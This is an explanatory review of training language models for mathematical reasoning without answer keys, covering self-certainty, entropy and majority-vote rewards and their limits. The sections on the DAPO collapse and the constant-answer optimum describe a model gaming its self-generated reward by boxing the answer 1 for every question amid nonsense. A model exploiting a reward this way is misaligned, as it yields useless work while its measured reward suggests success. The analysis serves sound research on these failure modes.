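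The advantage on LiveCodeBench depended on the strength of the KL penalty, though. With $\beta=0.005$, the setting in the table, Intuitor scored 15.3%, but with $\beta=0.0001$ it scored 9.0% and with no penalty 8.1%, both below the base model. The advantage disappeared on Qwen2.5-7B, where GRPO raised the score from 2.6% to 20.0% and Intuitor raised it to 19.0%. Some of the original gap may also have come from whether the model attempted the problem. In the paper's sample responses, the base model and the GRPO model sometimes just returned the prompt's placeholder, "YOUR CODE HERE".

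Intuitor also learned faster at first. After ten updates it had reached 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, compared with 59.6% and 75.8% for GRPO with reference answers. But both Intuitor scores were slightly lower by the end of training, 48 updates later. The model made all of its progress in mathematics in the first sixth of the run, which suggests that it learned something simpler than how to reason.

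Results on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model support this. It began with 0.2% on GSM8K and 9.0% on MATH500 because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Intuitor raised these scores to 15.2% and 36.8% after ten updates, again ahead of GRPO, and to 71.1% and 53.0% after 58. The model can hardly have learned school arithmetic that quickly without an answer key, so it must have known most of it already and learned to respond in the chat format. The much larger Qwen3-14B went from 48.0% to 86.4% on GSM8K, probably for a similar reason.

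This kind of learning works only if the model already produces some usable responses to reinforce. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B kept scoring near zero, which Zhao and colleagues think happened because it was unfamiliar with the chat format. Models with 7 billion or more parameters needed a simpler prompt and a lower learning rate to train stably. Training collapsed when the scorer was a frozen copy of the base model or when self-certainty was used directly as the loss, as a later section explains.

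If Intuitor mainly trains a model to use abilities it already has, it might work best as a warm-up before training with reference answers. One pass with Intuitor followed by one with reference answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, while two passes with reference answers gave 64.4%. Averaging the advantages from the two methods throughout training did not help.

### Rewards based on entropy

Other groups rewarded low entropy directly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in three ways, including reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward and fine-tuning the model to lower its token entropy on its own unlabelled outputs. On Qwen-7B, the reinforcement learning method matched or outperformed GRPO and a similar method trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

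The third method requires no training. It adjusts the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities as the model writes, to concentrate those probabilities. With this method, Qwen-32B matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a hard benchmark of scientific programming. The model cannot have learned anything new, because its weights did not change.

Training can also work with almost no data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports gains in mathematics, logic and coding from about ten gradient steps on a single unlabelled example. The model had 7 billion parameters and was pretrained from scratch on data carefully filtered to remove test questions, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorized answers. One example can't teach much mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had.

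Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT, uses the negative of the average token entropy as the reward in GRPO, with five responses per question. It improved most benchmark scores across six instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

However, they trained and tested on the same questions for every dataset except GSM8K. They present this as adapting a model to the questions it faces, and the training never used the answers. The approach is reasonable to study, but these scores don't measure accuracy on held-out questions.

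Whether entropy or self-certainty works better is unclear. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that RENT beat Intuitor by an average of 2.2 points over five benchmarks, but about three-fifths of that lead came from AIME, where RENT's advantage was about two problems. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty worked better on Qwen2.5-3B. Both rewards reached a similar peak, but accuracy then declined with the entropy reward and held steady with self-certainty. Their comparison started from a base model and RENT's from an instruction-tuned one, which may explain the difference.

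Token entropy has another weakness, which is that it can fall simply because the model settles on one way of phrasing things. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, therefore measured how spread out the meanings of the responses were. Their method, EMPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a question.
2. A set of rules, or a small language model for open-ended answers, groups the responses that mean the same thing.
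3. Each response's reward is its group's share of the total. If seven responses split four, two and one, the rewards are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.
4. Training skips any question on which the entropy of the groups is too high or too low.

Even the most common answer is unreliable when the entropy is very high, while very low entropy leaves little to learn and carries a risk of overconfidence. The small language model adds some outside knowledge about which answers are equivalent, but not about which are correct.

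Unlike RENT, EMPO trained on questions separate from the test benchmarks. It raised the average mathematics score of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from 30.7% to 48.1% in the preprint of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, and from 33.7% to 51.6% in the later conference abstract. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 32.1% to 50.1%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues think EMPO made the models more consistent at choosing good lines of reasoning from pretraining, and they don't claim that it taught new reasoning skills.

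### Better reasoning or better formatting

On most of these benchmarks, a model gets credit only if it finds the right answer and puts it where the grading program checks, usually in a box at the end, before reaching the limit on response length. A certainty reward could therefore raise the score by improving only the presentation.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by training the same six models with a reward only for correct formatting. They report that the format reward improved MATH500 accuracy by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 5.0 for RENT. They conclude that the model "is actually learning to think through difficult problems". But the models had trained on the same MATH500 questions, so the additional gain may only show that they answered these questions more consistently.

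GSM8K, the one benchmark with separate training questions, gives weaker support to their conclusion. RENT beat the format reward on three of the six models and lost on the other three. Mistral-7B scored ten points higher with RENT than with the format reward, but no other model gained more than one point.

Very little training signal may be enough to fix formatting. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random rewards of 0 or 1. It scored within half a point of the version trained on the format reward on all five benchmarks.

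In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two abilities more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, the base model Zhao and colleagues had used, and counted its correct answers on MATH500 regardless of format.

| Responses on MATH500 | Before training | After 20 updates | After 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
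| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |
| All wrong answers | 205 | 206 | 235 |

(For 40 updates, the paper prints the two totals the other way round, with 235 right answers. The totals here are the sums of its own detailed counts.)

In the first 20 updates, the number of correctly formatted right answers rose by 28, but the total number of right answers fell by two, so the whole improvement in the score came from formatting. In the Intuitor run on the same model, the MATH500 score rose by 34 problems, close to the 31 right answers that were in the wrong format here before training. The two runs differ in some details, but formatting could plausibly explain most of that gain too.

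Part of the formatting problem was that models didn't stop once they had an answer. In one example from *No Free Lunch*, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. Before training, it found the correct answer, $-13x+3$, but then kept expressing doubt about it until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates on token entropy, it solved the problem in a short response and put the answer in a box. After 80 updates, it added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5, got −5 instead of −13, and gave the wrong answer without checking.

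Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that this happened more generally. Words such as "but", "wait" and "however" tend to appear where the model is uncertain about what comes next, so training for certainty suppresses them. The frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses on MATH500 fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates of self-certainty training. Losing some of them helps a model that doubts correct answers, but losing too many makes it unlikely to notice its mistakes.

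The 3,072-token length limit probably contributed to the gains on MATH500. On AIME 2025, where models could write up to 20,480 tokens, no model gained more than about three problems. By the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B had fallen below their starting scores on that test, whether the reward was self-certainty or token entropy.

If certainty caused the gains, training a model to be less certain should hurt its performance. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, an undated blog post by Wang, describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to maximize entropy, with no reward for right answers, improved its MATH500 performance by 27.4%. The result comes from one model already specialized in mathematics, but it suggests that for some models almost any training of this kind can bring out abilities they already have.

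Certainty still carried some information about correctness. On MATH500, the model trained with Intuitor had higher self-certainty on its right answers than on its wrong ones, and the gap was clearer than for the GRPO model. But training on certainty did not increase the number of right answers in the one experiment that counted them regardless of format.

### Which models benefit

The starting model matters more than the choice of certainty reward. *No Free Lunch* compared self-certainty, token entropy, and the average log-probability of the response's tokens, and found that all three steadily lowered the policy's entropy. For self-certainty, one can see why from the gradient at a single step. Let $\theta_v$ be the raw score from which the model computes token $v$'s probability. Then

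$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p)}{\partial\theta_v}=p(v)-\frac{1}{|V|}$$

Raising self-certainty therefore means raising the score of every token with more than an equal share of the probability and lowering the rest. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the gradient is +0.45 for the likely token and −0.15 for each of the others. The gradient doesn't depend on which token is correct. This calculation is only a guide to Intuitor, which uses self-certainty to decide which sampled responses to reinforce rather than following the gradient directly.

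If the benefit comes from lowering entropy, models that start with low entropy should benefit less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this by blending the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then training each blend on self-certainty. The base model, with an entropy of 0.81, improved, and so did blends containing up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model, with entropies as low as 0.49. A blend with 20%, at 0.44, and the instruction-tuned model, at 0.38, improved little or not at all.

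Their longer runs show the same contrast. The table gives MATH500 accuracy during training on self-certainty.

| Starting model | Before training | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

The general base model improved briefly and then fell below its starting point, and the instruction-tuned model declined from the beginning. Only the model specialized in mathematics was still improving after 80 updates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues think its stronger knowledge of the subject let it reason well with less hesitation. That fits the conditions from Yang and colleagues, since strengthening a model's existing preferences does less harm when it already favors good solutions.

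Instruction-tuned models improved in some other experiments. Most of RENT's gains on these models were on questions used in training, and on GSM8K all of them except Mistral-7B improved by about a point or less. Intuitor's results are harder to reconcile with *No Free Lunch*. It raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on held-out MATH problems, while GRPO with reference answers reached 49.4%. Low starting entropy may make a gain less likely, but evidence from a few small models, mostly from the Qwen family, can't establish a general threshold.

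## Agreement among the model's own answers as the reward

A majority-vote reward depends only on a response's final answer, whereas a certainty reward depends on every token. The model answers the same question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one and 0 if it isn't. EMPO's reward for shared meaning is a graded version of this reward. In the Intuitor experiments, training with the majority-vote reward did as well on MATH500 as training on reference answers.

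### One group of sixteen

Let $a(y_i)$ be the final answer of response $i$ in a group of $N$ responses to one question. The most frequent answer, $\hat a$, becomes the pseudo-label, and the reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y_i)=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses. Seven answer 12, five answer 18, and the other four give four different answers. The mean reward is 7/16, or about 0.44. In the version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, each response that answers 12 gets an advantage of +0.56 and each of the other nine gets −0.44, whether or not 12 is correct.

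If 12 is correct, an answer key would have given the same rewards as the vote. If 18 is correct, a key would have given the five responses with that answer +0.69 each and the rest −0.31, so training on the vote makes seven wrong responses more likely and five right ones less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round. If none of the 16 responses is correct, a key would have given them all 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question, but the vote would still make 12 more likely.

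*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote also discards information about how the losing votes are spread. An answer with seven votes earns the same reward whether a single rival gets five votes or several rivals split nine, although the second result is a better reason to trust the winner.

### When the most common answer is right

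Voting works if correct reasoning tends to lead to one answer while mistakes lead to many. The right answer can then win without a majority, for example with 20% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 15%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the simplest case, a question with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one response is correct and $m$ the number of responses, which is odd so that there are no ties. The probability that the sampled majority differs from the answer the policy gives more often is at most

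$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

This probability shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, but that helps only if the policy's usual answer is correct. With $\rho=0.6$, the majority of 15 responses is right about 79% of the time and the majority of 65 about 95%. With $\rho=0.4$, these figures fall to about 21% and 5%, so taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A decisive wrong majority looks the same in the votes as a decisive right one, so Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting it generally requires outside supervision. Their method addresses only votes that another sample might have reversed, by making smaller updates on questions where agreement is low. It matched or beat the strongest competing majority-vote method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

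Such questions are common. When Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the responses to some problems agreed almost completely, while those to others split among many answers. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the correct answer is often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. This makes the vote least reliable on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

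### Training on the test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority-vote reward to train models on the benchmark questions themselves. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. "Test-time" here means that the model receives the test questions without their answers and changes its weights before giving its final responses. (Test-time scaling, a term that sounds similar, means spending more computation on each question without changing the weights.)

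For each question, the policy writes 64 responses. A vote over all 64 determines the pseudo-label, and GRPO trains the policy on 32 of the responses. Zuo and colleagues ran this separately on each benchmark, making 10 passes through MATH500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME 2024, then measured accuracy on the same questions. The table gives average accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

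| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

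The best-known of these results is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, or from about 4 of 30 problems to about 12. Like most of RENT's scores, these were measured on the same problems the model trained on. But Zuo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmarks it had not trained on, and it improved on those too. When they trained the same model on MATH500 using the real answers to the test problems, accuracy rose only a little faster than with the vote.

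Some of the gain came from learning to finish responses within the token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one, so difficulty can't have been the main reason for its low scores. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, which suggests that many were cut off. After training on those problems, the average was 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues think the gain was smaller there because the model knew too little of what the problems required. The smallest gains were on GPQA, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at about the level of guessing among four options, so a vote among its answers carried little information about which was correct.

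*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that a vote over 64 responses from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH500. After training, single responses were right 83.4% of the time on average, and a new vote was right on 85.2% of the questions. If training had only moved the model's answer to each question toward the initial majority answer, accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%, so training on some questions must have changed the answers to others.

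### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation they call the "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the pseudo-label even when it was also wrong, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the errors affect which answers training reinforces. If 10 responses in a group of 64 share a wrong answer, 2 are right and 52 are scattered among other wrong answers, the rewards for those 52 are correct, or 81% of the total. But the 10 responses that share an answer get +0.84 each and all the others get −0.16, so training makes only wrong responses more likely.

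Wilson and colleagues have a better explanation, based on how GRPO adds up the gradients of many questions before it changes any weights. They stored the gradient of every response in a batch and calculated what the update would have been with rewards from the vote and with rewards from reference answers. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the gradients of the other questions accounted for the rest.

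The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors add up across questions. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal, which points in a shared direction, eventually grows in proportion to that number. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared direction began to dominate at a few dozen questions, and the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward.

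As a result, the two updates pointed in nearly the same direction. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between them was 1 within the margin of error for all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the majority-vote update was still predicted to make correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

The pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Flipping 30% of the correct labels at random did not change the direction of the update. In expectation, random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ only shrink the update to $(1-2\varepsilon)$ of its size, so at 30% it is 0.4 times as large. Flipping the same share by a single rule for all questions destroyed the direction. The rule flipped the labels of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

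This helps to explain how TTRL could become more accurate than its initial majority vote. It also fits a result from the training run by Wilson and colleagues, in which the majority answer to held-out questions changed from wrong to right about three times as often as resampling would produce by chance. But the comparison used only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong responses. It left out those on which every response was wrong, where the vote can only reward a wrong answer. The agreement also holds for one update at a time, and the run with reference answers still ended ahead on held-out questions.

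Wilson and colleagues expect the vote to fail when errors are shared across questions, or when training repeats the same questions until the errors on them build up. TTRL made 80 passes through the 30 AIME problems, so their account explains TTRL's most famous result, the gain on AIME, less well than it explains the gains on MATH500.

### Self-Rewarded Training

Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) appeared in May 2025, a month after TTRL. It uses the same reward, but most of its results measure accuracy on questions not used in training.

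The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 questions. In place of GRPO, the researchers used RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each reward with the average of the other 31:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{31}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

For a binary reward, this differs from GRPO without the division only by a constant factor. They also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward.

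On all four test sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500), SRT on 12,000 problems from MATH gave about the same improvement as training with reference answers. SRT on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 matched and sometimes beat training with reference answers over ten passes through the data. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the base model's accuracy. The votes also became more accurate, so the model produced better labels for its next round of training.

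Both this run and the reference-answer run may have improved partly by producing complete, properly formatted answers, so their matching results do not prove that the model learned more mathematics. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base remained stable on MATH but had mixed results on the AIME problems.

### The collapse on DAPO

The third training set was DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 distinct problems. For the first few hundred steps, the model improved about as quickly with SRT as with reference answers. SRT's accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC peaked around steps 400 to 600 and then fell suddenly, while the reference-answer run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-generated reward jumped toward its maximum and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

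After 1,200 steps, the responses were useless. One question asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, another asked for a sum of alternating cubes, and a third concerned divisibility in different number bases. The original model had begun to work through each of them. The trained model boxed the answer 1 every time and surrounded it with near-random words and symbols. Its answer entropy had fallen to almost zero. The reward depended only on the boxed answer, so it did not discourage nonsense in the rest of the response.

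At 16 questions per step, one pass through the DAPO dataset takes nearly 1,090 steps, so accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any question twice. The drop can't have come from memorizing wrong answers to particular questions, and the model had learned something it could apply to questions it had never seen.

Collapse can also occur on easier training sets. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training on MATH ended in a sharp decline for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. SRT was stable on that dataset with two other models, so whether a dataset is safe may depend on the model.

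### Why one answer to everything earns full marks

The reward allows this outcome, and the proof is short. If $n_a$ of the $N$ responses to a question give answer $a$, the average reward for the group is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i=\frac{\max_a n_a}{N}\le 1$$

The average reaches its maximum of 1 only when all the responses agree. A policy that answers 1 to every question gives responses that always agree, so it earns this maximum reward on every question.

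A policy that is always right earns the maximum reward, but so does any policy that always gives the same answer to a given question, whether or not that answer is correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are $10^{90}$ ways to choose one answer for each of 30 questions. All of these sets of answers earn the maximum reward, though only one is entirely correct.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, make the same objection: a model could get the voting reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their method, CoVo, also takes the reasoning into account. It divides a response into steps and checks, after each one, which of the sampled final answers the model now gives the highest probability. Responses score higher when they point to their own answer early and consistently.

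This makes the reward harder to exploit as long as the sampled answers differ. If they are all the same, there are no competing answers to compare, and CoVo's formulas give every response the maximum consistency score. A separate bonus for less predictable reasoning discourages this uniformity, but it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH500 after training with CoVo, compared with 51.8% after training with GRPO and reference answers.

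The proof shows that a constant answer is optimal, but not that training will find it, and with a KL penalty a constant answer usually isn't optimal. Let $q_x(a)$ be the probability that the reference model answers question $x$ with $a$. The policy that always answers $a$ with the least KL divergence from the reference model keeps the responses that end in $a$ and drops the others. Its divergence is $-\log q_x(a)$, which is about 1.2 nats if $a$ is the most common answer and has a probability of 30%, but about 4.6 nats if $a$ is the answer 1 and has a probability of 1%. Both choices earn full reward, so the penalized objective is higher for each question's most common answer.

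SRT had such a penalty and collapsed anyway. The nonsense around the answer increased the divergence further without increasing the reward, so the collapsed policy was not the best one even under its own objective. The cause must therefore lie partly in how the model learns. The researchers suggest that giving the same answer to everything can be easier to learn than solving the problems, especially when the problems are hard. The model has to reason reliably to reach the same answer each time it works through a new question, but it can answer 1 every time without reading the question.

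The analysis by Wilson and colleagues suggests how this could start, although they did not study this run. When a model has no idea how to solve a problem, its answers may scatter, and a common small number such as 1 may win the vote with only a few responses. If that happens on many hard questions, the errors all make the same answer more likely, so larger batches don't cancel them.

The changing labels also contributed to the collapse. Training stayed stable when the votes were taken once from the original model and those labels were kept fixed.

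### Why thirty questions did not cause a collapse

SRT was also tested in the test-time setting, by training the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers. Accuracy rose quickly, then leveled off and stayed high without collapsing. The self-generated reward approached its maximum here too. The model gave the same answer nearly every time it attempted a given problem, as the objective encourages, but its answers still differed from problem to problem.

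They conjecture that the difference comes from dataset size. With 30 problems, the model soon settles on a stable majority answer for each by reinforcing the reasoning that led to it. Once all 32 responses to a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the reward stops changing the model. Learning therefore stops before the reward starts to favor giving the same answer to every problem.

A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still differ, so the model can keep earning more reward through greater agreement. Learning to answer one problem consistently does little to increase agreement on the next. A shortcut that produces agreement on any problem therefore increases the reward much more than learning a consistent answer to one more problem.

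This explanation fits both runs and follows from how advantages work, but it is still a conjecture because the runs differed in more than size. A direct test would be to train the same model on random subsets of DAPO, from 30 problems upward, and find the number of problems at which the collapse begins.

The same mechanism also limits the gains from test-time training. Once the answers to a problem agree, the reward no longer pushes the model to change them, even if they are wrong. After test-time SRT, a vote over 32 responses was only somewhat more accurate than the same vote before training, and the improvement was larger on larger test sets. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues saw such a large gain on MATH500, whose 500 problems gave the model many more questions to learn from before its answers settled.

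## Whether a self-generated reward adds information

Certainty rewards and majority votes both raised accuracy without an answer key, even though the reward came from the same model that needed the training. A sceptic can argue that such a reward can't teach the model anything:

1. Training calculates the reward from the model's own weights and samples, so the reward holds no information about the correct answers that the model lacked.
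2. On any one question, the reward can therefore only favor what the model already prefers.
3. Training strengthens those preferences and can't correct them where they are wrong.

The claim about information is close to a theorem. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a set of questions $Q$, $\theta_0$ the weights before training and $\theta_1$ the weights after it. If training uses only the old weights, the questions and random sampling, the data-processing inequality gives

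$$I(A;\theta_1\mid Q)\le I(A;\theta_0\mid Q)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training on a self-generated reward can't increase what the weights reveal about the answers. (The inequality assumes that no reference answers enter by another route. Researchers who pick a learning rate or a checkpoint by its benchmark score break that assumption.)

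A self-generated reward can make a model more accurate even if it adds no new information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its other responses across many wrong answers, so that the correct answer is its most common one. Learning to always give that answer would raise its accuracy on the question from 40% to 100%. Researchers disagree about how much improvement of this kind is possible and whether training can do anything else.

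### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information and ask why it helps anyway. Their answer is sharpening, or moving probability toward responses the model itself scores highly. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability the starting model gives to a whole response. Because this score comes from a frozen model, it can't drift during training, but it holds no more information than the starting model.

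A model doesn't always produce its most likely response, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose only four responses are possible. Three begin with "Let" and have a probability of 0.2 each, and the fourth begins with "First" and has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with "Let" because the probabilities of those three responses add up to 0.6. It therefore produces a response with a probability of 0.2 instead of the one with a probability of 0.4.

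Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the most likely response as "hidden knowledge", which the model contains but can't readily use. Sharpening makes it usable by raising that response's probability. They prove that greedy decoding always finds the response once its probability exceeds one half.

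With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for this reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.5$ the exponent is 3, so response probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The order of the responses never changes, as the sceptic would predict.

However, what the model "already prefers" depends on how preference is measured. In the four-response example, suppose the three responses that begin with "Let" all answer 12 and the fourth answers 18. A majority vote favors 12, while a reward for the probability of the whole response favors 18. Either reward could correct the other's mistake on this question, though neither contains information from outside the model.

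Sharpening also requires the model to find its most likely response by sampling. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty by averaging $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)$ over questions, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. If that response has a probability of 2% on every question, the measure is 50. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this measure. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement for some classes of model.

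One experiment tested the idea by sampling 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest probability, using seven models on six tasks. This beat a single random response for every model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some of them. It did badly when the model was already poor at the task. On GSM8K, one OpenAI model got worse because its most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

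Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the selected responses for four promising combinations. Accuracy on MATH rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and by about 9% for Mistral-7B, with an uncertainty of nearly 6 points. On GSM8K, Phi3.5-Mini gained only 2%. These figures are for the best checkpoint in each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains, but they show that training can build the benefit of choosing among many samples into the model.

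### Training on one question at a time

The strongest version of the sceptical case comes from a team that includes several of the researchers behind TTRL. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards based on certainty or agreement sharpen the initial distribution, and that this limits how far they can take a model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a match with an answer key.)

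For a majority vote, let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training reached the best policy for the current vote, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

An ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, three such updates raise the probability of an answer with 7 votes out of 16 from 44% to 68%, then 85%, then 94%. Real updates raise it by less. He et al. prove that the policy eventually gives only the initial majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every update.

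The paper reports that both assumptions held in its checks, but the first already rules out correction, so the theorem can't show that correction is impossible. The second assumption is also too weak for the conclusion as stated, since a probability could rise at every update and still level off at 0.8.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH500, one problem per run, using the average log-probability of the response's tokens as the reward. In 22 runs, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave under greedy decoding. Two of the other three runs changed a wrong answer to a right one, and one did the reverse. In the two corrected cases, the response with the highest reward was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong, which fits the idea of hidden knowledge.

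When they trained the same model on all of DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell under each of five self-generated rewards. They tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. They conclude that the starting model determines when collapse happens and that engineering can't prevent it.

Whether training collapsed depended heavily on the amount of data, so He et al. go too far in calling the collapse "inevitable". They trained on random subsets of DAPO, which directly tests the earlier conjecture about why SRT stayed stable on 30 problems. Training stayed stable for all 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. They attribute this to small sets changing the model only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model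 was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which seems a modest difference to account for a collapse.

Training on one problem could also correct another. Six more runs each trained the model on a single problem for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model still changed from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. But those were the same two problems that direct training had corrected in the earlier runs, so they may have been unusually easy to change.

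A larger experiment used 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the votes matched the reference answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. So reinforcing wrong answers on some problems can improve a model's accuracy on others. Since nearly all the votes were wrong, the improvement must have come from something other than correct labels, and it doesn't show that the votes taught the model any mathematics.

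Another problem for the sceptic is that a model can improve by judging its own solutions. He et al. trained models this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just above 60% to more than 80%. The reward is self-generated because the current model does the judging, so the reward changes with the model's weights. He et al. call it external because checking a sum is much easier than finding one.

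The check is a separate calculation, and its result can contradict the model's most common answer. The claim that a self-generated reward can only favor existing preferences is therefore less convincing for self-judging than for rewards based on votes or certainty. Self-judging still depends on the model's ability to check. In tests by He and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

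### Questions that share weights

Each update changes the weights used for all questions, although the argument about a single question was made as if each had its own model. Wilson and colleagues found that in large batches, a question's own gradient hardly affects the model's output on that question. In batches of eight, it accounted for between 3% and 30% of the change in that output, so a wrong vote matters more when batches are small.

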